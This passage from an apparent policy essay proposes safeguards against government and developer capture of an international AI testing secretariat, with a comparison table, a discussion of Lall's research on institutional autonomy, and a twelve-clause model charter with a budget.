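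Minority reports are even less of a burden. Ireland's objection to the tone of the interim International AI Safety Report took up little space and caused no delay. But a developer that can't get its view into the main text may settle for a dissent it can quote later, so dissents need to name their authors.

Governments with two or three AI specialists need help before the first draft, when they can still change the list of options. The secretariat could send them a short paper setting out the choices and pay for an adviser they choose and share. The EU similarly funds consumer and trade union representatives in standards work. That funding lets critics take part, but it's hard to tell how often they change a standard. A large donor could also take over this safeguard by paying the adviser directly.

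Expiry dates stop an old test from staying in use out of habit after models have outgrown it. In the setter model, however, they also give the drafter extra power. To avoid this, a basic test that governments have already approved should automatically replace any method that expires.

| Safeguard | Route of capture it blocks | Way round it | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment by several parties | One state or developer places its candidate | Control of the shortlist | Delay and bargaining | IPCC practice; no comparison of outcomes |
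| Single, staggered terms | Sudden takeover; hope of renewal | Leaving seats empty | Loss of experienced people | Case histories |
| Dismissal only for cause | Threats to the director | Cutting the budget | Mediocre directors stay | Bustani ruling, which came too late for him |
| Declared interests and recusal | Hidden financial ties | Lenient colleagues; secret proceedings | Privacy and paperwork | IPCC reform shows feasibility |
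| Limits on shares and job moves | Hope of profit or a job | Shares in rivals; jobs with investors | Fewer experts; pay while they wait | Banking and audit law; effect on AI tests unknown |
| Compulsory levy and separate payer | Repeat business for lenient evaluators | Lobbying over the fee | New law and administration | Good for collection, thin for assignment |
| Multi-year core budget | Earmarks and threats to leave | Raiding the reserve | Idle money | WHO's experience without one |
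| Guaranteed access | Withholding models or computers | Delay; a home government's veto | Security and staff time | Two short trials |
| Right to publish | Suppressing bad results | Excessive claims of secrecy | Disputes and possible leaks | Evaluators' own practice |
| Drafts and reasons | Private changes to the text | Early private talks; floods of comments | Staff time | IPCC and the EU Code |
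| Second team and dissents | A single drafter's choices | A second team with the same outlook | Extra drafting | Mostly theory |
| Early help for small governments | Drafts that suit well-staffed members | A donor picks the adviser | Salaries | EU funding of critics; effect unclear |
| Expiry into a basic test | Outdated tests; threats of no test | A weak basic test | Regular renegotiation | Mostly theory |

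### Independence on paper and in practice

Most of these safeguards are clauses in a charter, which may not change how people behave. Ranjit Lall, who had argued that large banks captured the Basel Committee, studied this problem in a 2017 article, *Beyond Institutional Design*, and a 2023 book, *Making International Institutions Work*. He argues that the main threat to an institution's performance is governments using it for narrow national purposes, more than officials escaping governments' control, and that institutions do better when their staff can make policy without such interference. But governments can ignore formal guarantees of autonomy, so Lall distinguishes formal autonomy from the freedom staff have in practice.

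Lall compared the performance of about fifty institutions, combining official evaluations by donor governments with his own survey of the institutions' staff. Institutions whose staff had more autonomy in practice tended to perform better, but formal rules were a poor guide to how much autonomy staff had. Staff had more autonomy when their work was technically complex and when their institution had lasting operational alliances with outside partners such as charities, companies and other international bodies. In a detailed comparison of food agencies, the World Food Programme, which delivers much of its aid through charities, did better than the Food and Agriculture Organization, which was more exposed to its member governments.

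Partners can help because they supply information and money that governments don't control. They can also complain publicly or lobby their own governments when one state tries to interfere. An AI secretariat whose tests run in twenty universities would be harder to silence than one whose tests run on a single government's computers.

The evidence is limited, partly because donor governments did the grading and may have given high marks to institutions that did what donors wanted. Charities may also prefer to work with an institution that already performs well, in which case the performance would explain the alliance. And many of the institutions deliver aid or services, which gives charities a large role that they wouldn't have in testing AI models.

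Lall's two projects also point to different dangers. Outside partners protect an institution from states, according to his book, but the outsiders in his study of bank rules were the large banks themselves. Developers would be the most useful partners for an AI body, since they own the models, but also the riskiest. Universities, independent testers and national institutes are safer allies, provided that developers don't fund most of them. Formal rules may still help these allies by giving them specific grounds for complaint if a government blocks a test without giving the reasons it promised.

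### Safeguards that get in each other's way

Strict conflict-of-interest rules can leave too few people to do the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names only a handful of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, and a few government agencies. If 60 people could do a job, but 20 own shares in a developer, another 12 recently left one and another 10 have research grants from one, a ban on all three ties leaves 18. If half of those are willing, there are nine people, too few for a team of 12.

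Recusal excludes far fewer people. If the 20 shareholders are divided equally among four developers, only five have to step aside from each test, and 55 of the 60 remain available. That is an overestimate, because it ignores the job moves, the grants and the shares in rivals. A sensible compromise is to ban financial interests for the few people who make final decisions and rely on recusal for everyone else.

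Even a team that owns no shares may have the developers' outlook, and Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning about such a "monoculture". Hiring more widely would help, but people from outside the field need time and training before they can run a difficult test.

Rotation has a similar drawback. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to move on from a company after a set period so that they don't grow too close to it, but Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators who already know a developer's systems to investigate accidents faster. Kalkar and colleagues are wary of evaluators working inside developers' offices at all, because they think this lets developers define what evaluation is for. Probably an on-site evaluator should stay long enough to understand the systems, and someone off site with no ties to the developer should review her conclusions.

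Publishing the details of a test can be dangerous when it concerns weapons or cyberattacks. Canada's AI safety institute wants evaluators to be as transparent as possible by default. According to UK AISI, the International Network has not settled how much to share when details of a method could help others reproduce a dangerous capability. Kalkar and colleagues suggest several levels of publication. The developer and the licensing authority would get the full report, standards bodies would get anonymous findings from many tests, and the public would get a statement of what was tested, the result and its limits. A developer could call a finding dangerous because it is embarrassing, so someone else has to decide which findings are dangerous.

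Openness can also help well-staffed lobbies more than the public. A company with ten lawyers gets more out of a published draft than a ministry with one engineer, who may not have time to read it. Longer deadlines would help the engineer but would also give the lawyers more time. Funding small governments and critics is a better remedy, although someone has to decide who should receive the money.

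Long terms, protected budgets and limits on dismissal make it harder to punish a body that deserves it. A director who consistently chose bad tests but committed no misconduct could stay for years. Governments can keep some control without deciding individual results by setting the body's priorities and commissioning regular outside reviews. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar division of control for their fund, in which a publicly accountable body approves the budget and fees while others choose the evaluators.

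### A charter for a small secretariat

The following charter is for a secretariat of 15 people that drafts test methods for ten governments and coordinates their joint tests. The secretariat costs $6 million a year. About $3 million goes on salaries, $1 million on computing, $1 million on travel, translation and security, and $1 million on safeguards. The safeguards are a second team ($400,000), advisers to small governments ($300,000), and pay for two departing staff a year while they wait to take jobs with developers ($300,000). By these rough figures, safeguarding independence might cost about a sixth of the budget.

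1. A committee of science academies proposes three candidates for director, and at least seven governments must agree on one of them. The director serves a single term of six years. This prevents one government from installing an ally or tempting the director with a second term.
2. Governments can dismiss the director only for serious misconduct, after a hearing before three outside judges, and with seven votes out of ten. Abstentions count as votes against. A two-thirds rule of this kind would have required 97 votes to remove Bustani, and his opponents had 48.
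3. All staff publish their shares, grants and previous employers. The director and the heads of testing own no shares in AI companies, and other staff stay out of tests that could affect the value of theirs. Nobody joins a developer within a year of testing its models. This deals with hopes of profit or a job.
4. Governments may lend no more than three of the 15 staff, and none of the three may lead a test. The secretariat's director decides on their work and writes the only assessment of it. This limits divided loyalties, although their ministries will still decide on their next promotion.
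5. Governments approve a three-year budget. They pay half of it themselves, and collect the other half from developers through a levy. No government or developer pays more than 15 per cent of the total, and nobody may earmark a contribution. A reserve of $3 million would replace the largest contributor for more than three years, which weakens any threat to leave.
6. Each government requires developers in its market to give the joint team access to new models, as far as its laws allow. A government that blocks a test must give the other nine its reasons within 14 days. The secretariat publishes a list of the models it couldn't test, so that a quiet refusal doesn't distort its findings.
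7. The secretariat publishes its results within 60 days, and "insufficient evidence" is an acceptable result. Developers have 14 days to identify trade secrets, and an outside panel settles disputes about secrecy or danger. This stops developers from burying bad results.
8. Governments receive a paper on the main options before anyone writes a draft. The governments with the smallest staffs choose two shared advisers to help them with it. This makes it harder for the secretariat and the best-staffed members to settle the important choices early.
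9. The secretariat publishes every draft, the comments on it, and minutes of meetings with developers. It replies to each argument once. The comment period lasts at least eight weeks, including one before the final draft, which is when private lobbying did the most to obscure the EU's Code.
10. A team from another institute, with different funders, writes its own scoring rules and repeats a sample of the tests. Any government can attach a signed dissent of two pages. This protects against both software errors and a drafter who offers only one option.
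11. Every test method expires after three years. If governments can't agree on a new one, a basic test that all ten approved at the start remains in force. The secretariat can then neither keep an outdated method alive nor threaten governments with having no test.
12. Universities or public institutes in at least five member countries keep working copies of the tests and the software. Governments vote each year on which risks the secretariat should study, and commission an outside review every five years. The copies give the secretariat allies if one government turns against it, and the votes and reviews give governments a way to correct it if it performs badly.

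Governments will probably resist the sixth clause most, because it limits what they can do with their own companies' models. The ten could leave out the promise to explain a block at first but keep the list of untested models, which the secretariat can publish without anyone's permission.
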